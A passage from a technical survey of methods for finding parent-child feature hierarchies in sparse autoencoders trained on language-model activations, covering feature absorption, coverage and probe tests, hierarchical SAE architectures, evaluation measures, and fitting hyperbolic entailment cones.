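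In ordinary TopK SAEs, pairs with higher coverage were still more likely to pass the alignment test. The paper tested 100 parents, each paired with the 20 features it covered best.

The result can depend on how the probe is fitted. In the earlier absorption example, a dog token has the activation $\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{d}$ and other animals have $\mathbf{a}$. The direction $\mathbf{d}$ alone separates dogs from everything else, so a probe trained to the widest possible margin would point along $\mathbf{d}$ and give the true parent a score of zero. A simpler estimate subtracts the mean activation of all other tokens from the mean activation of dog tokens. If 5% of tokens concern dogs and 20% concern other animals, this gives about $0.79\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{d}$, and the pair scores 0.62. The paper's probes did align with true parents, but scores from different kinds of probe are not comparable.

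In this example, the reconstruction score is 0.62 with or without absorption, because the parent's decoder direction does not change. Coverage falls from 1 to 0 with absorption. The reconstruction score can therefore help find true pairs that coverage misses, but only if one also checks pairs that fail the coverage test. *Tree SAE* requires both conditions, which suits its architecture, where a child can fire only if its parent does. In an ordinary dictionary, requiring both would discard the absorbed pairs.

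### Families of features that occur together

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for whole families of features instead of testing each pair separately. They trained SAEs on embeddings of over 420,000 abstracts of papers in astrophysics and machine learning. Each embedding represents a whole abstract, so two features occur together if the same abstract activates both. The method has five steps:

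1. Count how often each pair of features occurs together, and divide by how often one of them fires.
2. Discard links with a value below 0.1.
3. Keep the maximum spanning tree, which is the strongest set of links that connects the features without forming a loop.
4. Point each link from the more frequent feature to the rarer one.
5. Remove the parents and repeat, so that finer and overlapping families can emerge. They ran three rounds.

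The typical family had five to seven features. In astrophysics, children occurred with their parent about 7 to 12 times as often as with each other, as expected if the children were separate kinds of the same thing. In machine learning, the ratio was only 1.2 to 3.5. Between 23% and 41% of features belonged to a family that the researchers could interpret reliably with automated scoring.

These families are useful for finding candidate pairs, but their links are unreliable as parent and child edges. A threshold of 0.1 is far too low to show that one feature implies another, and it would admit a link between "telescope" and "galaxy", though neither is a kind of the other. Using whole abstracts makes this worse, because an abstract mentions many related things that would not activate features on the same token.

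The spanning tree also deletes true links. "Poodle" and "pug" both belong under "dog" and under "starts with P". These four links form a loop, so the tree can keep at most three. A tree on $n$ features has at most $n - 1$ links, whereas a dictionary in which most features have two parents has nearly twice as many. Repeating the process recovers some of the deleted links but is not guaranteed to recover them all.

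### Matching features across dictionary sizes

Another approach, based on feature splitting, is to look for a feature's parent in a smaller dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues matched each feature in a larger SAE to the feature in a smaller SAE whose decoder direction had the highest cosine similarity with its own. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so the direction of the edge is set by dictionary size, and the feature from the smaller dictionary is the parent.

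Some of the matches were the same feature in both dictionaries, with almost the same direction and description. Others were narrower versions of a feature in the smaller dictionary. But some features had little in common with their nearest neighbour, either in meaning or in the abstracts that activated them. Every feature has a nearest neighbour, so the method assigns every feature a parent, even when the smaller dictionary lacks its concept.

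Running both dictionaries on the same text would allow a coverage test on each match. The test might work better across two dictionaries than within one, because a small SAE with an "animal" feature but no "dog" feature has nothing to absorb the dog cases. The idea appears untested for this purpose.

Similarity between decoder directions within a single dictionary is much less useful. *Tree SAE* collected pairs with perfect coverage and measured the absolute cosine between their decoder directions. The average was 0.060 in a TopK SAE and 0.044 in a tree-structured one, while random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small would average about 0.029. Some of the collected pairs are certainly not true parent and child pairs, but the averages are too close to the random value for a cut-off to be of much use.

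### How often absorption hides a pair

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in 2024 with a task in which spelling settles the right answer. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that list words with their first letters, and they read the activation at the last word, before the model names its letter. They then compared the SAE features with a linear probe for each letter:

1. Find the feature that best detects the letter. Add further features only if each one raises the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. This step allows for harmless splits, such as separate features for "L" and "l".
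2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these features are off.
3. Estimate how much the model's answer depends on each remaining feature, by approximating the effect of switching it off.
4. Count the word as a case of absorption if one feature has a clearly larger effect than any other and its direction has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

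Absorption occurred in every SAE tested. These included hundreds of public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 or 65,000 features, and smaller sets for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider and sparser SAEs had higher absorption rates, and the rates varied greatly by letter. The feature that fails on "short" has an F1 score of 0.81 for words starting with S, so a good overall score does not rule out absorption.

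The rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out cases where several features share the absorbed direction and cases where the parent still fires weakly. The measurement also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has copied the information about the letter to a later position in the prompt.

Later work has changed the measure to avoid this problem. According to *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), the benchmark SAEBench no longer switches features off and instead measures how much each feature contributes to the probe direction. Chanin and colleagues had proposed such a variant. For a feature $i$ and a probe direction $\mathbf{p}$, it computes the share

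$$\frac{f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{p}}{\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{p}}$$

and counts absorption when this exceeds a threshold. In the example with full absorption, the "dog" feature contributes the entire animal direction on a dog token, so its share is 1.

*C²R* (2026), which proposes a training penalty against absorption, used the SAEBench task to check whether absorption is worse for rare concepts and found no sign of this in a Gemma 2 2B SAE. Rare letters such as Q, J and X had absorption rates below 0.1, and if anything, absorption rose slightly with frequency (rank correlation 0.40, p = 0.041). The check was meant to show that the penalty also works for rare features, so the rates may be lower than in an ordinary SAE. All these figures concern spelling in small models, and hierarchies of meaning may behave differently.

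Absorption changes the weights in a way that might help to recover the lost pairs. In the example with full absorption, the cosine between "animal" and "dog" is 0.71 for their decoder directions and −0.71 for their encoder vectors. Without absorption, both cosines are zero. Chanin and colleagues suggest using this kind of asymmetry to find hierarchies, though they warn that it may have other causes.

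When people can label the parent's concept, a more direct remedy is to train a probe for it on labelled text and use the probe in place of the parent feature when counting. A probe for "animal" should respond to dogs even if the "animal" feature does not.

### Outside taxonomies and the HiPACE test

A hand-built taxonomy such as WordNet can supply parent and child pairs without firing counts. One matches features to words and copies the links between the words, so "dog" goes under "animal" even if the two features never fire together. But WordNet does not cover features such as "starts with P" or errors in computer code, and it may order concepts differently from the model. A good fit between cones and these links would also mainly confirm that WordNet is hierarchical.

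In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether WordNet's categories are visible in SAE dictionaries at all. The test was part of their theory of absorption, a term they use to mean that children collapse into a shared direction. Chanin and colleagues use the term differently.

They predict this collapse once the cost $\lambda$ of using a feature reaches $\alpha^2 k/(k-1)$, for $k$ active children with private parts of length $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $k = 3$, this boundary is 0.375:

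| $\lambda$ | Cost of three child features | Cost of the parent alone | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.3 + 0.75 = 1.05 | children |
| 0.4 | 1.20 | 0.4 + 0.75 = 1.15 | parent |

Zhang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on artificial data of this kind, and the switch came within one step of the predicted sparsity budget in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, all with families of 16 children, the SAE kept the parent and child directions together.

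The next experiment used public SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small open model, and WordNet categories whose members are single tokens. A threshold was estimated for each family from the activations. The experiment also measured the gap between how well the dictionary's decoder directions match the family's shared direction and how well they match the directions of its individual members. Families with lower thresholds should collapse more easily and therefore have a larger gap, so threshold and gap should be negatively correlated.

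On the 50 families used to choose the measure, the correlation was −0.681 at layer 6 and −0.933 at layer 11, after adjusting for family size. On new families it was −0.605 and −0.914. In a control that replaced the true members of each family with members of other families, none of 500 shuffles gave a correlation as strong (p = 0.002).

The held-out test makes this fairly good evidence that real categories affect the structure of the dictionary. However, the measure was Zhang and colleagues' second attempt. They had preregistered a simpler one, the share of a family's words with the same most active feature, and required a correlation of −0.6 or lower. The correlation was +0.41, and a repetition on the larger Pythia-410m also failed. They attribute the failure to an effect of family size. The successful measure also differs between the two layers, and they have tested it on only one model.

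Adding a family's parent direction to the activations at layer 6 raised the model's preference for the parent category by a median of 0.0523. Adding a child direction had the same median effect. The experiment supports WordNet families as groups, but it does not determine which feature in a group is the parent, which an edge list must specify.

### A procedure for building the list

No published work appears to combine all these tests. The following order runs the cheap ones first, and its thresholds are only starting points:

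1. Divide the text into two halves. Build the list on one half and check it on the other.
2. Set aside features with fewer than about 100 firings, and very frequent features with no clear meaning.
3. Compute coverage in both directions for all remaining pairs. Merge features that cover each other almost completely. Keep a pair as a candidate if one coverage is at least 0.95 and the other is below 0.5.
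4. Train one probe for each child feature and list the five decoder directions that align best with it. Accept a candidate pair if both the parent and the child are on this list.
5. Look for absorbed pairs among features that are on the list but fail the coverage test. Train a probe for the proposed parent's concept on labelled text, and accept the pair if the probe responds to nearly all of the child's tokens. Mark these pairs, since they rest on different evidence.
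6. Follow the chains. If the list implies that "poodle" is an "animal", check that pair with the parent's probe too, and re-examine the links in the chain if it fails. Remove any loops, then delete links that other links already imply.
7. Replace the children with random features of similar frequency and repeat the tests, to estimate how many pairs pass by chance. Then have people judge a random sample of the accepted pairs without seeing the scores. If WordNet is to serve as a check, keep it out of the earlier steps.

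## Training a sparse autoencoder to learn a hierarchy

The tests in the previous section start from a trained dictionary, where absorption may already have kept some parent features from activating. Several research groups have instead changed the training so that general features stay active or the model includes links between parents and children. None of the designs below uses hyperbolic geometry, but their links could supply the parent-child pairs that entailment cones require.

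### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries inside one another. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the features in a fixed order and choose a series of increasing sizes. For each size $m$, the first $m$ features have to rebuild the activation without help from the rest. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, write the loss as follows (leaving out a term that keeps features from going unused):

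$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \left(\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|^2 + \lambda S_m\right)$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features and $S_m$ is their sparsity penalty. The earliest features appear in every term of the sum, so training tends to make them represent general concepts that are useful on many tokens.

The running example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the inner dictionary contains only "animal" and the full one contains "animal" and "dog". With the strengths held at 0 or 1, the loss on a dog token $\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{d}$ is:

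| | No absorption | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Inner dictionary: error | 1 | 2 |
| Inner dictionary: sum of strengths | 1 | 0 |
| Full dictionary: error | 0 | 0 |
| Full dictionary: sum of strengths | 2 | 1 |
| Total loss | $1 + 3\lambda$ | $2 + \lambda$ |

Absorption now gives a lower total loss only if $\lambda$ exceeds 0.5. In an ordinary SAE, the total would be $2\lambda$ without absorption and $\lambda$ with it, so absorption would reduce the loss at any positive $\lambda$.

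*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2025) summarises tests on Gemma 2 2B with the benchmark SAEBench, in which Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption and splitting than other designs and competitive reconstruction. It also notes that training takes more compute, because every level needs its own reconstruction, and that two training runs may not find the same features.

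A Matryoshka SAE doesn't link parent features to their children. The order of the features suggests which of two is more general, but someone still has to find the pairs with the tests from the previous section. Bussmann and colleagues tried two variants, and the levels are less distinct in the one that draws new sizes at random for each batch of training data.

### What narrow dictionaries mix together

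The table above assumes that the inner "animal" feature points exactly along $\mathbf{a}$. A slightly different direction does better. If a lone feature uses the unit vector $\mathbf{u}$ for both encoding and decoding, it rebuilds $\mathbf{x}$ as $(\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{x})\mathbf{u}$ and leaves an error of $\|\mathbf{x}\|^2 - (\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{x})^2$. With 5% of tokens about dogs and 20% about other animals, the best $\mathbf{u}$ is the one that maximises

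$$0.20\,(\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{a})^2 + 0.05\,(\mathbf{u} \cdot (\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{d}))^2$$

The "animal" feature now has a component along $\mathbf{d}$ about 0.24 times its component along $\mathbf{a}$, so it partly represents dogs. This change lowers the average error from 0.050 to 0.038.

Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging. They trained a one-feature SAE on artificial data with the same firing rates and found a ratio of about a quarter, close to the calculated value. A stronger sparsity penalty did not help, because the extra dog component never makes the feature fire on additional tokens.

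Unlike absorption, hedging comes from the reconstruction error. Shrinking the dictionary reduces absorption but makes hedging worse. Correlations between concepts can cause hedging even when the concepts don't form a hierarchy. For example, when two concepts tended to exclude each other, the feature for one included a negative component of the other.

To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to a trained dictionary and trained it further, alongside a copy without them. If an old feature had partly represented a concept that lacked its own feature, its decoder direction should change once that concept gets one. In one case, they added a single feature at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and it came to represent style sheets in web pages. The old feature whose decoder changed most along the new feature's direction represented "rel", an HTML attribute that links style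 sheets and other files to a page.

Across dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 features, hedging was far stronger at 4,096 features and below, and it did not reach zero even at the largest size. Nested designs are prone to hedging because their inner levels are narrow dictionaries. The decoder direction of a parent from an inner level may therefore lean towards those of its most common children, which makes it a less reliable guide to how general the parent is.

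Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent's encoder vector, and absorption subtracts some. Chanin and colleagues therefore give each level of the loss its own weight, so that the two distortions can partly cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level gave an almost perfect result.

They then trained five-level SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, with 128 features in the smallest level and 32,768 in the largest. Giving each level 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved scores on feature splitting and two other benchmarks over both the standard Matryoshka SAE and an ordinary SAE, while absorption stayed low. Scores on a further benchmark, which tests the removal of spurious correlations, were better with higher weights for the inner levels, and they could not explain why. They also show that no single set of weights can always balance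 the effects for every feature.

### A small dictionary inside each feature

Muchane and colleagues build the hierarchy into the architecture of what they call an H-SAE. It has an ordinary high-level dictionary, and each high-level feature has a small dictionary of its own. If "dog" is a high-level feature, its small dictionary might hold the breeds. The reconstruction is

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{j \in K(\mathbf{x})} \left(z_j \mathbf{d}_j + U_j\,\mathrm{SAE}_j(V_j \mathbf{x})\right)$$

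where $K(\mathbf{x})$ is the set of the 32 strongest high-level features, and $z_j$ and $\mathbf{d}_j$ are the strength and decoder direction of feature $j$. The matrix $V_j$ maps the activation into a space of only 4 or 8 dimensions. There the small dictionary picks one of its 16 or 64 low-level features, and $U_j$ maps the result back. A low-level feature cannot fire unless its parent does, and the small dictionaries of inactive features need no computation.

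The loss includes an extra term that asks the high-level features to reconstruct the activation without the low-level ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + 0.1\,\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\text{high}}\|^2 + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{ortho}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

Without the second term, the high-level features could end up only turning the low-level ones on and off. The orthogonality term discourages duplicate high-level features by penalising one feature's encoder for responding to another's decoder direction.

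Muchane and colleagues trained their hierarchical SAE on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, collected on Wikipedia articles in many languages. With 64 low-level features per parent, it reconstructed activations as well as a standard SAE that needs about four times as much computation. It also had less absorption on the first-letter task.

They avoided automated interpretability scores, which they consider misleading for abstract features, and instead tested whether a sentence and its translation activate the same features. They took the eight strongest features on the last token of each sentence and counted those that appeared for only one of the two, so the count could range from 0 (all shared) to 16 (none shared). For English and French it averaged 8.4 with the H-SAE and 9.8 with the standard SAE, and the other five language pairs showed similar gains. The improvement is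 modest, and about half of the strongest features still differ between English and French with the H-SAE.

Each low-level feature has exactly one parent, which the architecture assigns before training starts. Training determines only what the two features mean. The gate ensures that the parent fires whenever the child does, but it does not ensure that the child's concept is a kind of the parent's concept. Some of the results fit this relation well, such as a "question word" feature with "what", "where" and "who" below it. Others do not, such as "Stanford" under "Bay Area", which is a relation of place, and "divorce" under "marriage".

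### A series of dictionaries with learned links

*From Atoms to Trees* trains four complete SAEs side by side, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 features, and learns which feature in each is the parent of which features in the next. The paper calls the design HSAE, but its other term, a feature forest, is harder to confuse with the H-SAE. Each SAE has its usual loss, and each parent $p$ with children $C(p)$ adds the penalty

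$$\rho\,\Big\|f_p(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_p - \sum_{c \in C(p)} f_c(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_c\Big\|^2$$

with $\rho = 0.01$. This pulls the parent's contribution to the reconstruction towards the sum of its children's contributions. Training also replaces some parents by their children at random, so that the two become interchangeable. The stated rate is 5%, although the printed formula, read literally, would make the replacement 95% of the time.

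After every 5,000 steps, the training procedure assigns each feature a new parent, the feature in the next smaller SAE whose encoder vector is most similar to its own. The 20% of features with the weakest matches get no parent, which avoids the forced matches of the nearest-neighbour method.

Because each SAE reconstructs the whole activation, the children here replace their parent instead of adding to it. On a dog token, the "dog" feature must supply both $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{d}$, whereas in an H-SAE it must supply only $\mathbf{d}$. Parents and children in separate SAEs also have separate sparsity budgets, so training is less likely to turn off a parent when its child is active. Absorption can still occur between features of the same SAE.

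The experiments used layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 50 active features per SAE. The main figures for the smallest and largest dictionaries, with independently trained SAEs for comparison, are as follows (higher is better in every row):

| | 2,048, forest | 2,048, independent | 16,384, forest | 16,384, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.612 | 0.613 | 0.710 | 0.712 |
| Absorption score | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.922 | 0.844 |
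| Automated interpretability | 0.807 | 0.813 | 0.869 | 0.861 |

The links barely worsen reconstruction, and the largest dictionary has clearly less absorption. Parents and children also fired together more often than in a forest built afterwards from independent SAEs, but that comparison is somewhat circular because the penalty trains for this agreement. In a more independent test, a language model judged whether the examples of two linked features were hierarchically related, and the trained forest also scored higher.

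Each feature has at most one parent, which must be in the level directly above, so the features form a set of trees with up to four levels. A child can still fire without its parent.

### One dictionary with gates

*Tree SAE* combines the nested loss with a strict gate. It divides a single dictionary into layers and gives each feature a parent in some earlier layer, or none. If $f_c$ is a child's ordinary strength, its final strength is

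$$f_c^*(\mathbf{x}) = \begin{cases} f_c(\mathbf{x}) & \text{if } f_p^*(\mathbf{x}) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the "animal" feature stayed off on dogs, the gate would therefore switch off "dog" as well. The loss is the sum of the reconstruction errors after one layer, after two layers and so on, so apart from the gate it is a Matryoshka loss.

The gate alone would still allow a child to have an unrelated parent that happens to be on. The paper argues that the nested loss prevents this. Let $S_p$ and $S_c$ be the cosines of the parent's and the child's decoder directions with the direction of the child's concept. If the two decoder directions are perpendicular and the strengths are the best possible, the losses are

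$$\text{ordinary: } 1 - S_p^2 - S_c^2 \qquad\qquad \text{nested: } 2 - 2S_p^2 - S_c^2$$

The ordinary loss is zero whenever $S_p^2 + S_c^2 = 1$, even if the parent contributes nothing. The nested loss is 1 if the parent contributes nothing, 0.5 if parent and child contribute equally, and 0 if the parent points exactly at the child's concept. Training therefore pulls the parent towards its child. This pull alone would make the parent a copy of the child, but a parent with several children cannot match them all and will probably learn what they share.

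Every few thousand training steps, an algorithm finds child features that have not fired for 10 million tokens and moves them, regardless of their meaning, to parents with a large accumulated reconstruction error. A feature therefore gets its parent first and is then trained to be useful under it, whereas the feature forest links each feature to the parent it already resembles.

The main experiments used activations from layer 5 of GPT-2 small and about 24,600 features arranged in two or four levels. Tree SAEs reconstructed these activations better than Matryoshka and TopK SAEs did. They scored about the same as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption, splitting and interpretability, and both designs did much better than TopK SAEs on absorption and splitting. On the stricter test from the previous section, which also requires the decoder directions to align, Tree SAEs had substantially more valid pairs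 than any other design. Their built-in parent-child links passed this test slightly more often than pairs found by coverage.

Sibling features fired together less than 3% of the time, so they respond to largely different cases. But some links still fail the alignment test, and the rigid structure leaves more features unused than other designs do. The paper doesn't measure hedging, though its first layer, which has 1,536 or 6,144 features, may well be prone to it.

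### Choosing features one at a time

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, leave the loss alone and change the encoder. Their matching-pursuit SAE picks features one after another:

1. Start with the whole activation as the remainder.
2. Find the feature whose decoder direction has the largest dot product with the remainder.
3. Subtract that feature's contribution.
4. Repeat with the new remainder, for a fixed number of steps.

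Suppose a dog token has the activation $2\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{d}$, and the dictionary contains both $\mathbf{a}$ ("animal") and $\mathbf{d}$ ("dog"). The encoder picks "animal" first, with strength 2, and then "dog" to account for the remainder. After each step, the remainder is perpendicular to the feature just chosen, which suits a hierarchy where each level adds detail missing from the level above. According to *Tree SAE*, the method recovered an artificial hierarchy that Matryoshka SAEs could not fully reconstruct.

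Matching pursuit did much worse at this on language-model activations. In *Tree SAE*'s comparison on GPT-2 small, it gave the best reconstruction of any design but more absorption and splitting than even a plain TopK SAE, and less interpretable features. The selection rule may be why, since choosing the best match first favors features that combine parent and child. If the dictionary also contains the combined direction $2\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{d}$, scaled to length 1, that feature has the largest dot product with the dog token and explains it completely, leaving nothing for the "animal" feature to explain.

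### The kinds of hierarchy that result

The five designs compare as follows:

| Design | Source of the links | Levels tested | Parents per feature | Does the parent always fire with the child? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | found afterwards | 2 to 6 nested sizes | any number | no |
| H-SAE | fixed by the architecture | 2 | 1 | yes |
| Feature forest | learned from similarity | 4 | at most 1 | no |
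| Tree SAE | reassigned to use idle features | 2 or 4 | at most 1 | yes |
| Matching pursuit | found afterwards | no set levels | any number | no |

All three designs with built-in links produce trees, so a feature such as "poodle" can have only one parent. Getting a DAG, in which a feature can have several parents, requires extracting the links after training. The built-in links are therefore convenient for training cones, but they omit any additional parents.

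### How to judge a learned hierarchy

Most of these papers use their own measures, which makes their results hard to compare. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) propose a common standard in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* It has seven requirements, each with a measure that needs no human labels:

| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | how similar the inputs that activate a feature are to each other |
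| Hierarchical abstractness | share of links in which the child's inputs are more alike than the parent's |
| Sibling similarity | average cosine between the typical inputs of a parent's children |
| Activation implication | how often the parent is on when the child is on |
| Activation dominance | how often the parent is at least as strong as the child, when both are on |
| Frequent refinement | how often at least one child is on when the parent is on |
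| Conditional correlation | rank correlation between the strengths of the parent and its strongest child, when any child is on |

The first measure, the monosemanticity score, also serves as the basis for the second. For a feature with strength $a_i$ on input $i$ (rescaled to run from 0 to 1), and with $e_i$ an embedding of that input, it is

$$s_m = \frac{\sum_{i,j} a_i a_j \cos(e_i, e_j)}{\sum_{i,j} a_i a_j}$$

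Pictures of dogs resemble each other more than pictures of animals do, so "dog" should score higher than "animal". On ImageNet, an image collection with a hand-built hierarchy, the child scored higher than its parent in 94% of links. But a meaningless feature that is active on unrelated inputs also scores low and can be mistaken for an abstract one. Abstractness is therefore informative only once the parent is known to be interpretable.

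Activation implication is the coverage measure from the previous section. A low value indicates ordinary absorption, which Grandien and colleagues call hard absorption. They also describe soft absorption, in which the parent stays on but weakens as the child gets stronger. For example, if "animal" has strengths 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 on four inputs, while "dog" has 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, coverage is 1, but dominance is only 0.5 and the correlation is −1. A test that records only whether features are on or off would miss this problem.

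These two measures make sense only as averages. Grandien and colleagues give the example of an egg, which a model may identify with more confidence than it identifies any connection to chickens.

### Results on images

Grandien and colleagues applied the measures to SAEs trained on visual data. Two of the three source models, CLIP and DINOv2, turn whole images into vectors. The third, Gemma 4 E2B, is a language model that also accepts images, but the researchers used only its activations on image patches, with no text prompt. The findings therefore apply to text only by analogy.

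Each SAE had about 6,100 features, of which 64 were active at a time. The H-SAE has its own links. For the other SAEs, the researchers linked two features if the parent was active in at least 90% of the cases where the child was, weighted by the child's strength. They then removed small fragments, parents with very many children, and links that other links imply. This procedure excludes pairs that hard absorption has separated, so the surviving links score better on activation implication than the dictionary as a whole.

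They tested two kinds of Matryoshka SAE. One nests dictionary sizes, as Bussmann and colleagues do. The other nests sparsity levels: the 64 strongest features must rebuild the input, and so must the strongest 128, 256 and so on. The comparison also included EWG-SAE, which splits the features into separate groups with different sparsity penalties. On CLIP, the resulting hierarchies had these sizes:

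| Design | Linked features | Links | Features at level 3 or deeper | Parents per child | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 3,011 | 80 | 1.5 | 11.0% |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 2,641 | 3 | 3.2 | 13.6% |
| Matryoshka, nested sizes | 1,012 | 1,683 | 2 | 1.8 | 10.7% |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 6,170 | 1,147 | 2.1 | 11.2% |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 5,776 | 0 | 1 | 11.5% |
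| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 6.1% |

The values in the parents-per-child column are the paper's link counts divided by the number of features that have a parent. Wherever the method allowed several parents, the average was well above one, which suggests that a tree would discard many links. However, some of the extra parents may be near-duplicates, since about 1,700 features in the SAE with nested sparsity overlapped heavily with a sibling.

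The plain TopK SAE already did well on abstractness and sibling similarity, so a sensible hierarchy can emerge without special training. But its dominance and correlation were low, and its parent features often fired without any of their children. EWG-SAE brought no real improvement.

Nested sparsity gave the best results overall. It was the only design with a substantial third level, and its parents and children fired together more consistently. Its features became clearly more specific from the first level to the second, but only slightly more specific below that. Nested sizes also reduced absorption, but the features they linked were mostly abstract, and parents were more abstract than their children at a rate close to chance.

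Joint firing was reliable in the H-SAE, as its gate guarantees, but abstractness was close to zero. One parent represented kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no recognisable connection to it, and the images for one child had no common theme. This seems to contradict the clear examples that Muchane and colleagues found in text. However, the models in those examples had at least 8,000 high-level features, while Grandien and colleagues' model had 361, so the smaller dictionary may explain the difference as much as the change from text to images does.

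Matching pursuit again had the best reconstruction and the worst hierarchy. On CLIP, no two features fired together often enough for the procedure to keep a link between them. When Grandien and colleagues built links from a different similarity measure, the child was more specific than the parent in only 3% of them.

Soft absorption affected every design. The average correlation between parents and their strongest children was positive in each design, but many families had a negative correlation. Grandien and colleagues suspect that relaxing the sparsity constraint would fix this, and argue that a less sparse SAE with a consistent hierarchy could be more useful than a sparser one without it.

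Some links satisfy the measures even though the child is not a kind of the parent. The best SAE put angels under "birds", presumably because of their wings, and both swimming pools and billiard tables under "pool". CLIP learned from images paired with captions, so it can group unrelated things that share a word. A language model's features might be at least as prone to such links, and cones trained on them would place billiards and swimming under the same parent.

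## Placing features in cones

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an SAE trained on language-model activations that uses entailment cones or any other hyperbolic latent space. The closest work maps the activations themselves into hyperbolic space without learning a dictionary. The blog post *What Hyperbolic Geometry Reveals About How LLMs Reason* uses small probes to map the 3,584-dimensional activations of two 7-billion-parameter models into a 5-dimensional Poincaré ball. The inputs are 1,000 logic problems whose steps form chains of one to five links.

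Cones can still be fitted to an existing dictionary, because the WordNet method needs only a list of parent and child pairs. The simplest way is to leave the SAE unchanged and give each feature a second set of coordinates, a point in a ball of perhaps five or ten dimensions, used only to record the order of parents and children. Since the SAE doesn't change, errors in the ball cannot harm its reconstruction, but the ball also cannot restore parent features that the dictionary has lost.

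### The energy of a pair

To fit the points, Ganea and colleagues measure how far a child $y$ lies outside the cone of its parent $x$. They call this the energy of the pair:

$$E(x, y) = \max\big(0,\; \Xi(x, y) - \psi(x)\big)$$

As before, $\Xi$ is the exterior angle and $\psi$ the half-aperture. The energy is zero inside the cone. Outside it, the energy is the angle the child would have to rotate about the parent to enter the cone.

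Training on true pairs alone would allow useless solutions in which cones contain far too much, so the loss also includes pairs that are not on the list:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{(x,y) \in P} E(x, y) + \sum_{(x,y) \in N} \max\big(0,\; \gamma - E(x, y)\big)$$

$P$ is the set of true pairs (positives) and $N$ the set of false ones (negatives). A negative pair adds nothing to the loss once the point lies outside the cone by at least the margin $\gamma$. Ganea and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.01$ radians, or about 0.6°, and make ten negatives for each positive by replacing one of its two members at random.

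In the worked example of the cone section, "pine" lay just outside the cone of "animal", with an exterior angle of 21.9° against a half-aperture of 17.7°. The difference is 4.2°, or 0.074 radians. What this costs depends on whether the pair belongs on the list, so suppose that a feature in the same place stood for "cat" instead:

| Parent, possible child | True pair? | Energy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
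| animal, dog (at 5°) | yes | 0 | 0 |
| animal, cat (at 10°) | yes | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| animal, pine (at 10°) | no | 0.074 | 0 |
| animal, pine (if it were at 5°) | no | 0 | 0.01 |

The last row shows a weakness in the formula. A false child adds the same 0.01 to the loss anywhere inside the cone, so the gradient there is zero and this term never pushes the false child out. Only other pairs that involve the same features can move it. A simple change would be to use $\Xi - \psi$ for the negatives without cutting it off at zero. "Pine" at 5° would then add about 0.125 to the loss, and this amount would fall as "pine" moved towards the side of the cone.

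### Moving the points

Training can bring "cat" into the cone by turning it 2° towards the axis, since the cone reaches 8.0° from its axis at norm 0.6, or by moving "animal" inward from norm 0.30 to about 0.27, which widens its cone enough to include "cat". Moving "cat" straight outward would not be enough, because the cone's shadow ends at 9.6°. Gradient descent combines these changes, and the inward pull on parents causes problems later.

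An ordinary gradient step ignores the fact that lengths on the map are distorted. The Riemannian gradient corrects for this by dividing the ordinary gradient by the square of the local scale factor:

$$\nabla^R \mathcal{L} = \left(\frac{1 - \|x\|^2}{2}\right)^2 \nabla \mathcal{L}$$

The factor is about 0.21 at norm 0.3 and 0.0001 at norm 0.99, so the same ordinary gradient changes a point's coordinates about 2,000 times less at norm 0.99 than at norm 0.3. Strictly, the point should move along a geodesic. Ganea and colleagues derived the exact formula, found no significant gain over adding the step to the coordinates, and used addition, which takes less computation. After each step, the optimizer must move any point that has entered the hole at the centre back to the hole's boundary, and any point that has left the ball back inside.

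The starting positions matter more than the exact form of the step. Ganea and colleagues report that different branches of the hierarchy have to be well separated early on, and suspect that the loss has many poor local solutions. The flat region inside each cone is probably one reason. Their best results came from this sequence:

1. Train Poincaré embeddings for 100 epochs, starting with a gentler burn-in phase. These use distance alone and put linked features near each other.
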